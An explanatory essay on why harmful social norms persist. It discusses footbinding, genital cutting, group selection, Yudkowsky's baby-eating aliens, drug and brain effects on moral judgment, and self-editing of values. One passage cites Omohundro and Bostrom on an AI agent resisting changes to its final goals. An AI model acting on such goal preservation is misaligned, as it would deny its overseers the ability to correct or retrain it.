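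When a girl was about six to eight, her mother bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly day and night. Footbinding caused severe pain for six to ten years and left women largely unable to walk far from home. Mackie cites an estimate that one girl in ten didn't survive it. The custom spread from China's imperial palace in the tenth or eleventh century to the upper classes and then to the lower classes. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the region.

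On Mackie's account, footbinding began as a way for emperors and other men with many consorts to keep those women from other men. Lower-ranking families wanted their daughters to marry up, so they copied what higher-ranking men demanded. Once bound feet were a condition of a respectable marriage at every level, the original reason no longer mattered. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese parents thought binding was useless but did it for the sake of their daughters' marriages.

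Suppose a good match for a daughter is worth 10 to her parents, and sparing her the pain is worth 4. Suppose too that her chance of a match equals the share of families who would accept her as a bride.

1. If every family insists on bound feet, binding gives the parents 10 and not binding gives them 4, so they bind.
2. If a share s of families would take either kind of bride, not binding gives 4 + 10s. This is better than 10 only if s is above 60 per cent.
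3. If those families also refuse brides with bound feet, binding gives only 10(1 − s). Not binding is then better once s is above 30 per cent.
4. If families who have given up binding can arrange to marry their children to one another, each gets 14 at once, whatever everyone else does.

A law against foot-binding does little unless it changes what parents expect other parents to do. The Manchu rulers of China banned the practice in 1665 with severe penalties, and the ban failed completely. The campaign that succeeded used a pledge. In 1874, missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the 1890s, larger societies took the pledge to the rest of the population. They also used Chinese terms to argue against binding and told people how foreigners saw it. One of these societies eventually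 had 300,000 members.

Foot-binding had lasted for most of a thousand years, but it disappeared within about a generation in Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing. This is what one would expect of a convention after it passes its tipping point. Mackie gives the share of females with bound feet there as 99 per cent in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to successive groups of girls, since women couldn't reverse the effects of binding.

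Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer another explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly rural women. They argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork that their families needed, and that it ended as factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work. This would explain why the practice declined at different times in different places, which Mackie's theory would have to explain by the timing of campaigns. The two accounts are compatible, because cheap cloth could have increased the benefit of leaving feet unbound until enough families stopped binding for the local convention to collapse. But if Bossen and Gates are right, the pledges did less to end footbinding than Mackie thinks.

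Foot-binding also fits poorly with Cofnas's claim that norms are less stable when they frustrate evolved impulses. A mother's impulse to protect her daughter is about as strong as any, yet mothers did the binding. That impulse helped sustain the convention, because a daughter with unbound feet risked staying unmarried and having a worse life.

### Genital cutting

Mackie thought female genital cutting worked the same way as foot-binding. The practice ranges from pricking to infibulation, which removes most of the external genitals and closes the wound except for a small opening. Like foot-binding, it is close to universal in many communities that practise it, women carry it out and defend it, and families regard it as a condition of proper marriage. Mackie predicted that public pledges within groups whose members marry one another would end it.

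In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had invented such a pledge without knowing of his article. That was encouraging, but villagers who have publicly promised to stop have a motive to say they have stopped even if they haven't.

The theory also predicts that if cutting is a convention within a community, a family will cut if most others do and not otherwise, so communities should have rates near zero or near 100 per cent. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer truthfully about an illegal or contested practice, so the researchers checked the toenails of girls starting school for henna, which families put on a girl's feet when she is cut. The communities' rates were spread over a wide range instead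 of clustering at the two ends, and families who cut lived next door to families who didn't.

Other evidence also suggests that most of the variation is within communities. Marc Bellemare, Lindsey Novak and Tara Steinmetz (2015) analysed surveys of about 310,000 women in 13 West African countries. On average, 87 per cent of the variation in whether women wanted cutting to continue came from differences between individuals and households, and the rest came from differences between villages or larger areas. This figure measures opinions rather than cutting itself, but a strong local convention should produce less disagreement than this within a village.

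These findings are hard to reconcile with the simple version of Mackie's theory, though not with every version. Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr showed in 2020 that people can all be conformists without producing an all-or-nothing pattern, if they differ enough in how much they value the practice. Some will stop when a tenth of their neighbours have stopped, while others never will. The rate of the practice can then settle at any level, and persuading a few families may have little effect on the rest. The three researchers add that campaigns often recruit people already inclined to stop, who are the least useful for getting others to stop.

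A group other than the village, or a tie other than marriage, may also keep the norm in place. In parts of Senegal and the Gambia, female genital cutting seems to matter most for a young woman's standing among older women, whose support she needs after she moves to her husband's family.

Attitudes can change without a coordinated pledge. Vogt and colleagues (2016) produced films for Sudanese audiences in which an extended family argues about whether to cut its girls. People who watched the films became more favourable towards uncut girls, and the effect lasted longest for a film that dealt with both family values and marriage prospects. This change in attitude does not establish that viewers later cut fewer daughters. On current evidence, foot-binding in some districts was plausibly a convention, while genital cutting in Sudan looks more like a custom that many families support for various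 reasons, with some pressure from others.

### Competition between groups

*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a model in which harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because what matters is whether a norm is costly to follow, not whether it benefits anyone. If that held in general, about half of all customs should be harmful, and rules as strange as those of the child-eating aliens should appear regularly. But something seems to eliminate many of the worst norms.

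According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, punishment can stabilise food taboos, dress codes and genital cutting as easily as cooperation, and only competition between groups favours the norms that benefit a group. This process, which researchers call cultural group selection, needn't involve war. Henrich and Boyd point out that a group with useful norms may grow faster, and that people in poorer groups may copy their richer neighbours.

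Migration erases genetic differences between groups more easily than differences in enforced norms, since a peaceful man who moves to the raiding village soon goes raiding to avoid the fines. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010) base their argument on this difference in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues had published models in which culture sometimes makes cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd and colleagues reply that those models mostly assume learning is too slow, relative to migration, to keep groups different.

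Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) estimated how fast the process could work. They collected ethnographers' reports on small warring societies in New Guinea, where the survivors of a badly defeated group would scatter and join other groups. About 2 to 31 per cent of groups disappeared this way each generation, depending on the region. From these rates they concluded that a useful custom would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others.

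A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose one group in 100 has a useful norm. Groups with the norm never break up, but 20 per cent of the others do in each generation, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, per generation. For the norm to reach 90 per cent of groups, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. That takes about 30 generations, or 760 years at 25 years a generation. If only 2 per cent of the other groups broke up in each generation, it would take more than 8,000 years. Both figures are optimistic, because no real norm protects a group completely. The norm could spread much faster if groups copied successful neighbours, but people would have to be able to tell which customs made those neighbours successful.

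Losing a war doesn't always end a people's custom. The Manchus, who didn't bind their own women's feet, conquered China in the seventeenth century, but their Chinese subjects went on binding for another 250 years. The Chinese vastly outnumbered the Manchus and went on marrying one another, whereas the losers in New Guinea scattered among people with other customs and had to fit in.

Even where competition between groups works well, it would select only against the pointless raids, which get some of the village's men killed and provoke reprisals. A village that gave up profitable raids on weak neighbours would grow more slowly than villages that kept raiding, and after enough generations those villages might hold its land.

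## Could a species evolve to treat eating its children as good?

A village that keeps raiding because the raids pay does its killing abroad. In Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a species of aliens kills its own young. Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate some points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. The first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, explains how the species came to think of this killing as good, and in the comments below it Yudkowsky and Shulman argued over whether that could have happened. The imagined history runs as follows:

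1. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young in each spawning season, as many fish do.
2. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Tribes guarded the farmland and kept all their young in a shared pen.
3. The tribes could never grow enough food for all the young. But no parent gained by having fewer, because whoever put more young into the pen could expect more of them to survive.
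4. Tribes that killed most of the young raised more adults in the end, since each survivor got more food and attention.
5. Tribes punished any parent who hid a child or went easy on his own, much as human tribes punish traitors.
6. The emotions behind this punishment later became the basis of honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe.

By the time human explorers meet the aliens, the aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". About one child in a hundred survives. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest as the adults eat them. Their parents love them and think it noble to overcome that love.

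One reader pointed out that the benefit to the group explains how the aliens came to value eating children, but plays no part in their moral reasoning. Another reader, commenting on the third chapter, *The Super Happy People*, supposed that the aliens dislike suffering as much as anyone but think the cull matters more. If so, their value system is harmful, but they aren't cruel in the ordinary sense.

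The aliens have their own survival argument. In some of their stories, wise beings from other worlds explain that no species can develop intelligence and cooperation without eating its babies, and that any species that managed it would destroy itself in war. Like humans, the aliens can draw only on their own history.

### The trouble with a shared pen

Shulman asked why the aliens hadn't kept each family's young in a separate pen. Parents could then have fed their own children and matched the number they had with the available food. Many animals on Earth feed their young selectively, for example by letting the runt starve. This helps both the parent and the group, because food no longer goes to young who will die anyway. The shared pen helps the group only if nearly everyone obeys a demanding set of rules. Shulman therefore expected selective feeding to evolve first and spread.

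A species could not evolve to treat eating its children as good if parents were unable to tell their own young from others. Barkow, quoted in Hanson's *Adapted Aliens* (2014), imagined extraterrestrials like this, who do not know whose children are whose and have no concept of parenthood. But the parents in Yudkowsky's story must be able to recognise their children, because they are tempted to spare them.

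Shulman's second objection was that a shared pen rewards people for contributing no food. He later gave figures for a tribe that make this easy to check. Its members spend 90 per cent of their effort on breeding and 10 per cent on food for the pen. They produce 5,000 young and can feed 30. Shulman didn't give the number of adults, so suppose there are 30, which keeps the tribe the same size. Suppose also that births and food are each proportional to the effort spent on them, and that the young are culled regardless of parentage.

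1. Each adult has about 167 young, of whom one survives on average.
2. An adult who stops growing food and only breeds has about 185 young. The tribe can now feed only 29.
3. He can expect 29 × 185/5,019 survivors, or about 1.07. Everyone else can expect about 0.96.

The idler leaves 11 per cent more offspring than his neighbours, and the tribe shrinks. Selection within the tribe would therefore reduce the food supply towards nothing. The tribe can last only if a second rule makes people work. Shulman thought this rule would be fairly easy to enforce, since the others would only have to notice who brought little food, not remember how many young each adult had produced.

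### Shulman's numerical example

He then argued that the second rule would largely end the cull. Suppose an allele (a gene variant), which Shulman called X, makes its carriers punish anyone who does not spend most of his effort on food, and anyone who fails to punish such people. He claimed that everyone in a tribe with X would have more surviving offspring and that the tribe would defeat its rivals. The first row below gives his figures, and the other rows follow from them if births and food stay proportional to effort.

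| Effort spent on breeding | Young born | Young the tribe can feed | Young eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 30 | 4,970 |
| 10% | 556 | 270 | 286 |
| 5.1% | 285 | 285 | 0 |

A tribe that reversed its priorities would raise nine times as many adults. It would still eat about half its young, so X would not abolish the practice unless the rule were even stricter. Shulman accepted that enforcement would be imperfect and some eating would continue. He denied only that a tribe would continue to produce a hundred times as many young as it kept.

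Whether X could spread from a single carrier is harder to settle. If the carrier works hard but can't make anyone else do so, about 19 of the 4,852 young in the pen are his. His extra work lets the tribe feed 38 of them, but it greatly reduces his own chances and mostly feeds the others' children. He can expect only about 0.15 survivors, while each of the others can expect 1.3.

If he can make the whole tribe work, each adult has nine surviving offspring. If punishing people leaves him with six instead of nine, and 99 other tribes carry on as before, carriers of X rise from 1 in 3,000 of all adults to about 1 in 540 in one generation. Their share of his own tribe falls from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent, so X still depends on competition between tribes. The cull also depended on that competition, but X gives the tribe a much larger advantage.

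Shulman's example works if one or two carriers can coerce a tribe. He thought they could, because others would help them punish people if their threat was believable. Yudkowsky thought that a lone carrier would suddenly regard his neighbours as evil and they would throw him out. Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment gives Yudkowsky some support, because in that model a lone enforcer cannot punish people enough to change their behaviour. Shulman had two replies. First, a demand for more food does not conflict with the instinct to eat children, so the neighbours would have less reason to object. Second, the rule about eating children must itself have begun with a few enforcers, so the story could not have started if a few enforcers can never succeed.

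### How much do infants take to produce?

Yudkowsky's better reply addressed the figure of 90 per cent. He assumed that infants take little effort to produce and that adults eat them just before they start growing quickly and need a lot of food. If a tribe devotes 10 per cent of its effort to producing 5,000 young and 90 per cent to feeding 30 survivors, cutting out nearly all the unnecessary births would let it feed only about 33. Yudkowsky added that the cull might weed out children with weak immune systems or poor intelligence, so having fewer births could even be a disadvantage.

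This weakens the example but does not refute it. Starting from equal numbers, tribes that raised 33 adults for every 30 raised by their rivals would outnumber them ten to one after about 24 generations. Raising the infants must also take considerable resources, since the story gives them full-sized brains and the tribe has to keep thousands of them alive until they can talk. Shulman made a similar point about the brains. He asked why the species hadn't evolved into dwarfs if small bodies can support full intelligence, since 500 tool-using dwarfs would surely beat one giant of equal intelligence.

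Neither of them discussed land. The example assumes that nine times the work produces nine times the food. A tribe already farming all its territory would gain much less from extra work, and X would then have only a small advantage even if breeding took up 90 per cent of everyone's time.

### Punishment, war and missed improvements

Yudkowsky agreed that selection between groups rarely has much effect in nature. He argued that his aliens were an exception because they could recognise individuals, keep track of reputations and punish those who failed to punish. Their tribes also exterminated one another. The aliens had no separate sexes, so the winners of a war had no reason to spare the females, and a defeated tribe left no descendants. He also assumed that farming and childcare worked better on a large scale, since otherwise tribes would have broken up into families. Under these conditions,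 a parent who fed only his own young would be cheating, and the tribe would punish him.

Yudkowsky compared the aliens to ants. Some worker ants try to lay their own eggs and others stop them, although the workers in a colony are not perfectly related. Shulman replied that a worker's interests are already so close to her sisters' that the colony needs little enforcement. Yudkowsky then cited research on policing among clones, whose interests should be even closer. The ants show that policing can evolve in animals much less clever than chimpanzees. They are weaker evidence that unrelated parents would enforce the killing of their own children, because the sacrifice is much greater and the parents share few genes with those who benefit.

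Yudkowsky also mentioned the flour-beetle experiment, in which selection between groups produced more cannibalism. It gives his argument little support, because the cannibal beetles came from the line that Wade selected for small populations, while the tribes in the story win by raising more adults.

His last defence was that evolution often misses simple improvements. X would need several changes at once, and they might never have occurred together. Many real species do lack traits that would obviously help them. But the same defence would work equally well for any invented history, and it gives no reason to think the complicated arrangement would have appeared before the simple one.

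Another reader asked why the young didn't eat one another, since a child who killed its penmates would be more likely to survive the cull. Selection should then favour young who grew fast and had small brains, not the talkative children in the story. Something similar happens on Earth in the sand tiger shark, whose largest embryo eats its siblings in the womb.

### Once everyone does it

Early in the exchange, Shulman had conceded that if eating children became universal among these aliens, parents who fed only their own young could not arise. He also allowed that punishment much stronger than any human society has known could keep the practice going. He concluded that the story contains "no contradiction, but there is a probabilistic surprise". These concessions matter more for the survival argument than most of his objections, because they imply that the aliens, though an unlikely species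 to find, might stay as they are if they existed.

His later argument about X partly contradicts this. He introduced X into a world where every tribe already culled its young, and he expected it to greatly reduce the practice. A universal cull could therefore persist despite selective parents but still decline under a stricter rule about work.

The story rules out that route too, though neither of them said so. After the aliens discovered the scientific method, they came to think that a large group of people could make a reasonable mistake and need not die for it. The aliens who accepted this killed all those who did not. Their wars then ended and the tribes merged into a single society, which executes only individual heretics. X spreads because the tribes that have it outgrow and defeat the tribes that don't. Once there are no rival tribes, it stops spreading, so world peace would make the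 practice more secure. Hanson argues in *Adapted Aliens* that a very old species should reflect its recent environment more than the one it first evolved in. These aliens' recent environment is a society that kills dissenters, so his argument gives no reason to expect improvement.

The 99 per cent of children who are eaten would object most to the cull, but their objections affect the next generation only if they help some of the children to escape. Discussion of the story can have the same bias. In the comments on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a review of the story by the science-fiction writer Peter Watts, one reader remarked that people had mostly discussed the morality of the 1 per cent who survive.

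### What an invented species can show

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he needed aliens who ate babies, so he started with them and wrote the explanation afterwards. He said he knew of no fact in evolutionary biology that the aliens would contradict, but that in real life he would have to think the question through again from scratch.

An example like this can refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who says that no cooperative, peaceful and scientific species could have a harmful value system has to find a step in the aliens' history that could not happen. Shulman, who knew the subject and was trying to find fault, found only unlikely steps. The example cannot show how often such species arise. It is also a less reliable test of possibility than it looks, because an author can leave out whatever would make the history fail. For example, the story doesn't explain what stops idlers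 from starving the pen, and readers might never have noticed if Shulman hadn't asked. Foot-binding is better evidence that parents can go on harming children they love, because it happened.

Shulman thought that many evolutionary paths lead to values at least as abhorrent as those of the child-eaters, and that these paths probably account for a large share of evolved civilisations. It looked to him like the great majority, though he said it was very hard to be confident. He complained that the child-eaters were too improbable to make a good warning, and that Yudkowsky should have started from something common among species on Earth and altered it slightly. Yudkowsky challenged him to name an example that was both more probable and more abhorrent, and Shulman didn't do so in that discussion. A species descended from something like lions, whose males came to value killing their rivals' cubs,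 would be an obvious candidate for a more probable example. Nobody has a way of estimating how many civilisations have values like these, so Shulman's view of their share is an informed guess.

### The births they could have prevented

Once the aliens had advanced technology, they could have altered their bodies so that each parent had only one child, which would have left enough food for every child and no reason for a cull. They chose not to, because they regarded the cull as the central truth of life. Fewer births would have served them better if they had cared only about well-fed adults or a strong tribe, so this choice is the clearest sign in the story that they value the eating for its own sake. In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, they also turn down a more powerful species that proposes to change them.

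One of the human officers wonders whether someone could convince the aliens that they are wrong. The ship's expert on alien psychology advises against trying. She says the aliens have no concept of forgiveness, and that if they ever came to see their history as humans do, nothing could stop them from hunting down and exterminating themselves.

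## Would people edit away their own wish to help others?

Yudkowsky's aliens could have altered their own minds but chose not to. Humans can't yet make that choice, because nobody knows how to add or remove a particular value. But injuries, drugs and electric currents can change how people judge and treat one another.

### What brain damage does to moral judgement

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotions such as compassion and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage there, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients had broadly normal intelligence but had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they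 would do what each one proposed.

The groups differed mainly over 13 scenarios in which the reader could help more people by directly harming someone, such as smothering a baby to save several people. Patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. So if healthy people agreed 20 per cent of the time, patients would agree about 54 per cent. The study had only six patients, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

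Losing most of their compassion didn't give the six patients a harmful value. All of them still refused to harm anyone for selfish reasons, for example by abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives, and that when these rules conflicted they chose to save more lives because they had no strong feeling against the harm.

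These patients were injured as adults, so they had already learned the rules. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, and also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Perhaps children need the emotions in order to learn the rules, though two cases are too few to establish that.

Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with such damage were less willing than other people to harm one person for the sake of many.

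### Drugs that change the price of a shock

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers (24, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician) citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effect of the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers answered similar dilemmas on citalopram, on a placebo and on a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. Citalopram made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save many.

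Siegel and Crockett (2013) report in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that nearly all of this effect came from the volunteers who scored higher on a test of empathy. But serotonin may just make people hold back from anything unpleasant. In another experiment they describe, people in a bad mood were more likely to answer "not permissible" whether the question was about harming someone or refraining from harm, so a change in answers need not reflect a change in values.

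A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked volunteers to trade money for mildly painful electric shocks, which went either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Each volunteer made 172 decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them at the end. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, their model says that a person accepts m more money for s more shocks if

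(1 − κ)m > κs.

Here κ is the weight the person gives to pain. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit.

In a group of 89 volunteers, those on a placebo valued a shock to the stranger at 44p on average, and those on citalopram valued it at 73p. The value they put on a shock to themselves rose from 35p to 60p, so the drug made people more averse to pain whoever felt it, rather than specifically more concerned about strangers. Another 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine. On the placebo, people were more reluctant to hurt the stranger than themselves. Levodopa removed any clear difference, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. κ is the closest thing in this research to an adjustable level of concern about harm, and a single dose of a common drug can change it.

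### Electrodes and currents

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, most often to relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man. With the stimulator on, he could move well but was manic and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted it to end the mania, he was rational but bedridden. They asked him to choose between the two states while he was rational, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

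Cases like this have led many ethicists to warn that deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients in 2006, and many of them no longer felt like themselves. But Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles in 2018 and found that the warnings mostly relied on a handful of reports. A patient's character may also change because of the disease, changes in medication or the strain of adjusting to better health. The Dutch man's case shows that stimulation can change behaviour dramatically, but nobody has good figures for how often it does.

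Currents applied through the scalp have much weaker effects. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) tried to synchronise activity in a frontal and a parietal area of the brain while people chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Participants chose the more generous division 16 per cent of the time with a current that cycled 72 times a second, 15 per cent with sham stimulation and 14 per cent with a slower current. The researchers had predicted this increase, and that it would occur mainly when participants were getting less than their partners, which it did. But the estimated effect was slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be a chance result.

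These methods make a broad tendency somewhat stronger or weaker, but they don't let people choose their values. A doctor can't, for example, remove someone's concern for the people in the next valley and leave the rest of their character alone. The effects of the drugs and currents have been shown only over short periods.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Suppose people could edit away their wish to help others. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would probably kill some if he took it. He judges the pill by the values he has now, even though he wouldn't regret taking it afterwards.

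The general argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a goal, U. If it keeps U, it will later choose action a, the best available action by the standard of U.
2. If it changes its goal to V, it will later choose action b, the best by the standard of V.
3. The agent has to decide now, so it compares the two futures by the standard of U.
4. By that standard, b can't be better than a. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing its goal, and it loses something if b is worse.

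Steve Omohundro made this argument about artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. The agent would want to prevent the alteration because its later self would destroy what it now wants to preserve. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom calls preserving one's final goals "goal-content integrity". He thinks it could matter more than survival to software that can copy itself, since any copy with the same goals would continue to pursue them.

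An autumn raider who thinks the raids are good would refuse a pill that made him pity his victims, just as Gandhi would refuse one that made him want to kill. If everyone in a population reasoned this way, self-modification would preserve whatever values they already had, and would be no more likely to end a harmful value system than a kind one.

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals after all:

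- **Other people can see its goals.** The raider might take the pill if the people in the next valley would trade only with someone who no longer wanted to kill them, and he wanted the trade more than the raids. But a gentle man might also make himself vengeful to deter bullies.
- **Other people care what its goals are.** The raider might change to please his wife.
- **It has goals about its own goals.** He might want to be a compassionate person.
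- **A goal takes up more room than it is worth.** Software might delete a goal that almost never affects its choices. If the raiders were programs on an empty island, they might delete their wish to kill outsiders.

Each of these could also remove a kind value. A man might harden himself to please a cruel wife, for example.

### What people want to want

Humans are less protective of their goals. Bostrom observes that people often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. People also change some values on purpose. For example, a man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing he will come to love the child for its own sake.

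The Gandhi argument assumes that an agent judges every change by one consistent standard, but people have several standards that conflict. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have that want. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving, while a willing addict is glad to have the craving. If a pill could end it, the unwilling addict would take the pill and the willing one would refuse, even if they craved the drug equally.

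A raider who is ashamed of enjoying the killing would therefore have a reason to take the pill. A nurse who lies awake worrying about her patients might wish she cared less about them. Whether a wish to help survives editing would depend partly on whether people approve of having it, and Frankfurt's account does not imply that they will.

Some people have disapproved of their own kindness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed two cases in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps a slave escape and thinks himself wicked for it, because he accepts the morality of a slave-owning society. Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers in 1943 that they should be proud of carrying out mass murder without giving way to human weakness. Himmler treated pity as an obstacle, so he would have had good reason to give his men a pill that removed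 it.

Most people probably value their compassion too much to edit it away. In a 2008 study of psychological enhancement, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that young people were more reluctant to take drugs to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as kindness and empathy, than to improve abilities such as memory. This roughly fits the Gandhi argument, though the participants answered hypothetical questions about increasing these traits. Their reluctance would also make it harder to persuade people to become kinder.

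### Ten small pills

People might still give up in stages what they would refuse to give up all at once. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. He might have planned to stop after five pills, but when he decides about the sixth, he is a little less reluctant to murder than he was when he made the plan.

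Suppose a man is offered ten pills. Each removes a tenth of his original concern for others and comes with a payment that he values at 0.6 points. He does more harm as his concern falls, and the total harm is ten points multiplied by the square of the share of concern he has lost. That makes 0.1 points after one pill and 10 after all ten. At each stage, he multiplies the harm that the next pill would add by the share of his original concern he still has.

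| Pill | Concern before taking it | Harm it adds | Harm as he weighs it then | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 3rd | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 4th | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| 6th | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.6 |

If his concern stayed at its original level, he would take three pills and refuse the fourth, because it adds 0.7 points of harm and gives him only 0.6. But by then he has only 70 per cent of that concern, so he counts the harm as 0.49 and takes the pill. He comes closest to refusing at the sixth pill, but he takes that too. He ends up gaining 6 points and causing 10 points of harm, a trade he would have rejected at the start.

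The same process could gradually remove cruelty. People in the next valley might give a raider a sack of grain each time he slightly reduced his wish to kill them. Which values a person edits away depends on what other people will reward, or on what else the person wants.

Alexander's solution is to choose a stopping point beforehand and arrange a penalty for passing it. This can work if the person sees the danger before the first pill and can't cancel the penalty later. It would be harder with changes that don't come as a series of pills, since people may not notice that they have started.

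### Relief, advantage and pressure

In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes how a series of small self-edits might begin. Someone has a bad day and edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent to him, so he edits his brain a little more. Sotala was writing about happiness, but compassion can also be painful, and a nurse kept awake by it might make her first edit only to sleep better.

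People accept changes to their desires when they expect to benefit. Many pay for semaglutide, which reduces appetite, because they want to be thinner or healthier more than they want to enjoy large meals. The Dutch patient accepted mania so that he could move. Concern for others could also change as a side effect. Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who had taken paracetamol rated other people's pain as less severe. The experiments were small and used imagined pain, so they are weak evidence about how anyone treats a real person in pain. But people take paracetamol to relieve their own symptoms, and few would check whether it also made them care less about others.

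Editing could also give people an advantage over their rivals. A debt collector who felt no pity might collect more, and his colleagues might have to choose between copying him and losing their jobs. Sotala expects such pressure to make refusal difficult, because someone else will accept the change and outcompete those who refuse. The pressure would affect the whole population, including people who would never otherwise have chosen the edit.

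Few people would be likely to ask a doctor to remove their wish to help others. They would be more likely to weaken it while trying to get something else. The Gandhi argument gives little reason to expect them to avoid this, because it applies only to changes that people foresee and judge as a whole.

### The Russian nobleman

Some people do foresee that they may change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks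 as someone else.

Suppose he changes his mind in middle age and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that her husband can't release her from her promise, because only the young man she made it to could do that, and in a sense he no longer exists. Most people would say that her husband is still the same person, and that people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit's case is persuasive mainly because the young man's plan is so much more generous than the older man's.

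A young landlord could use the same document to stop himself from freeing his serfs if he ever became soft-hearted. His wife would then have to help him keep to a harmful plan after he had stopped believing in it. The nobleman also can't know in advance whether he will change his mind because comfort has corrupted him or because he has learned something, for instance that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. If he binds himself completely, he will have to keep to his plan in either case.

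The document ensures that the peasants will get the land whatever he later thinks, but it doesn't preserve his socialism. A population that feared losing its kindness could likewise set up laws and institutions that were hard to undo, but these would last only as long as enough people were willing to enforce them.

### Moral enhancement

Some philosophers want to use biology to make people kinder. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas argued that it would sometimes be permissible for people to change their own emotions to have better motives. He chose examples that almost any moral theory would condemn, such as a strong aversion to people of another race or an impulse towards violence. A man who hated his racial aversion could take a drug to reduce it, if one existed, just as he might now try to reduce it by reflection.

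Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go much further in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple weapons, and that technology now allows a few people to kill enormous numbers. Suppose that everyone could obtain such a weapon, and that each person had a one in ten billion chance of using it in any year. With eight billion people, the chance that somebody would use it in a given year is

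1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(8 × 10⁹),

or about 55 per cent. A treatment that reduced everyone's risk by nine-tenths would lower this to about 8 per cent.

The treatment would do nothing if the people who might use the weapon refused it, as the Gandhi argument suggests many would. Persson and Savulescu had recognised in a 2008 article that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. They concluded that a safe treatment should probably be compulsory, as education is. People would then no longer choose whether to change their own values, and whoever made that choice for them could use the power for other purposes.

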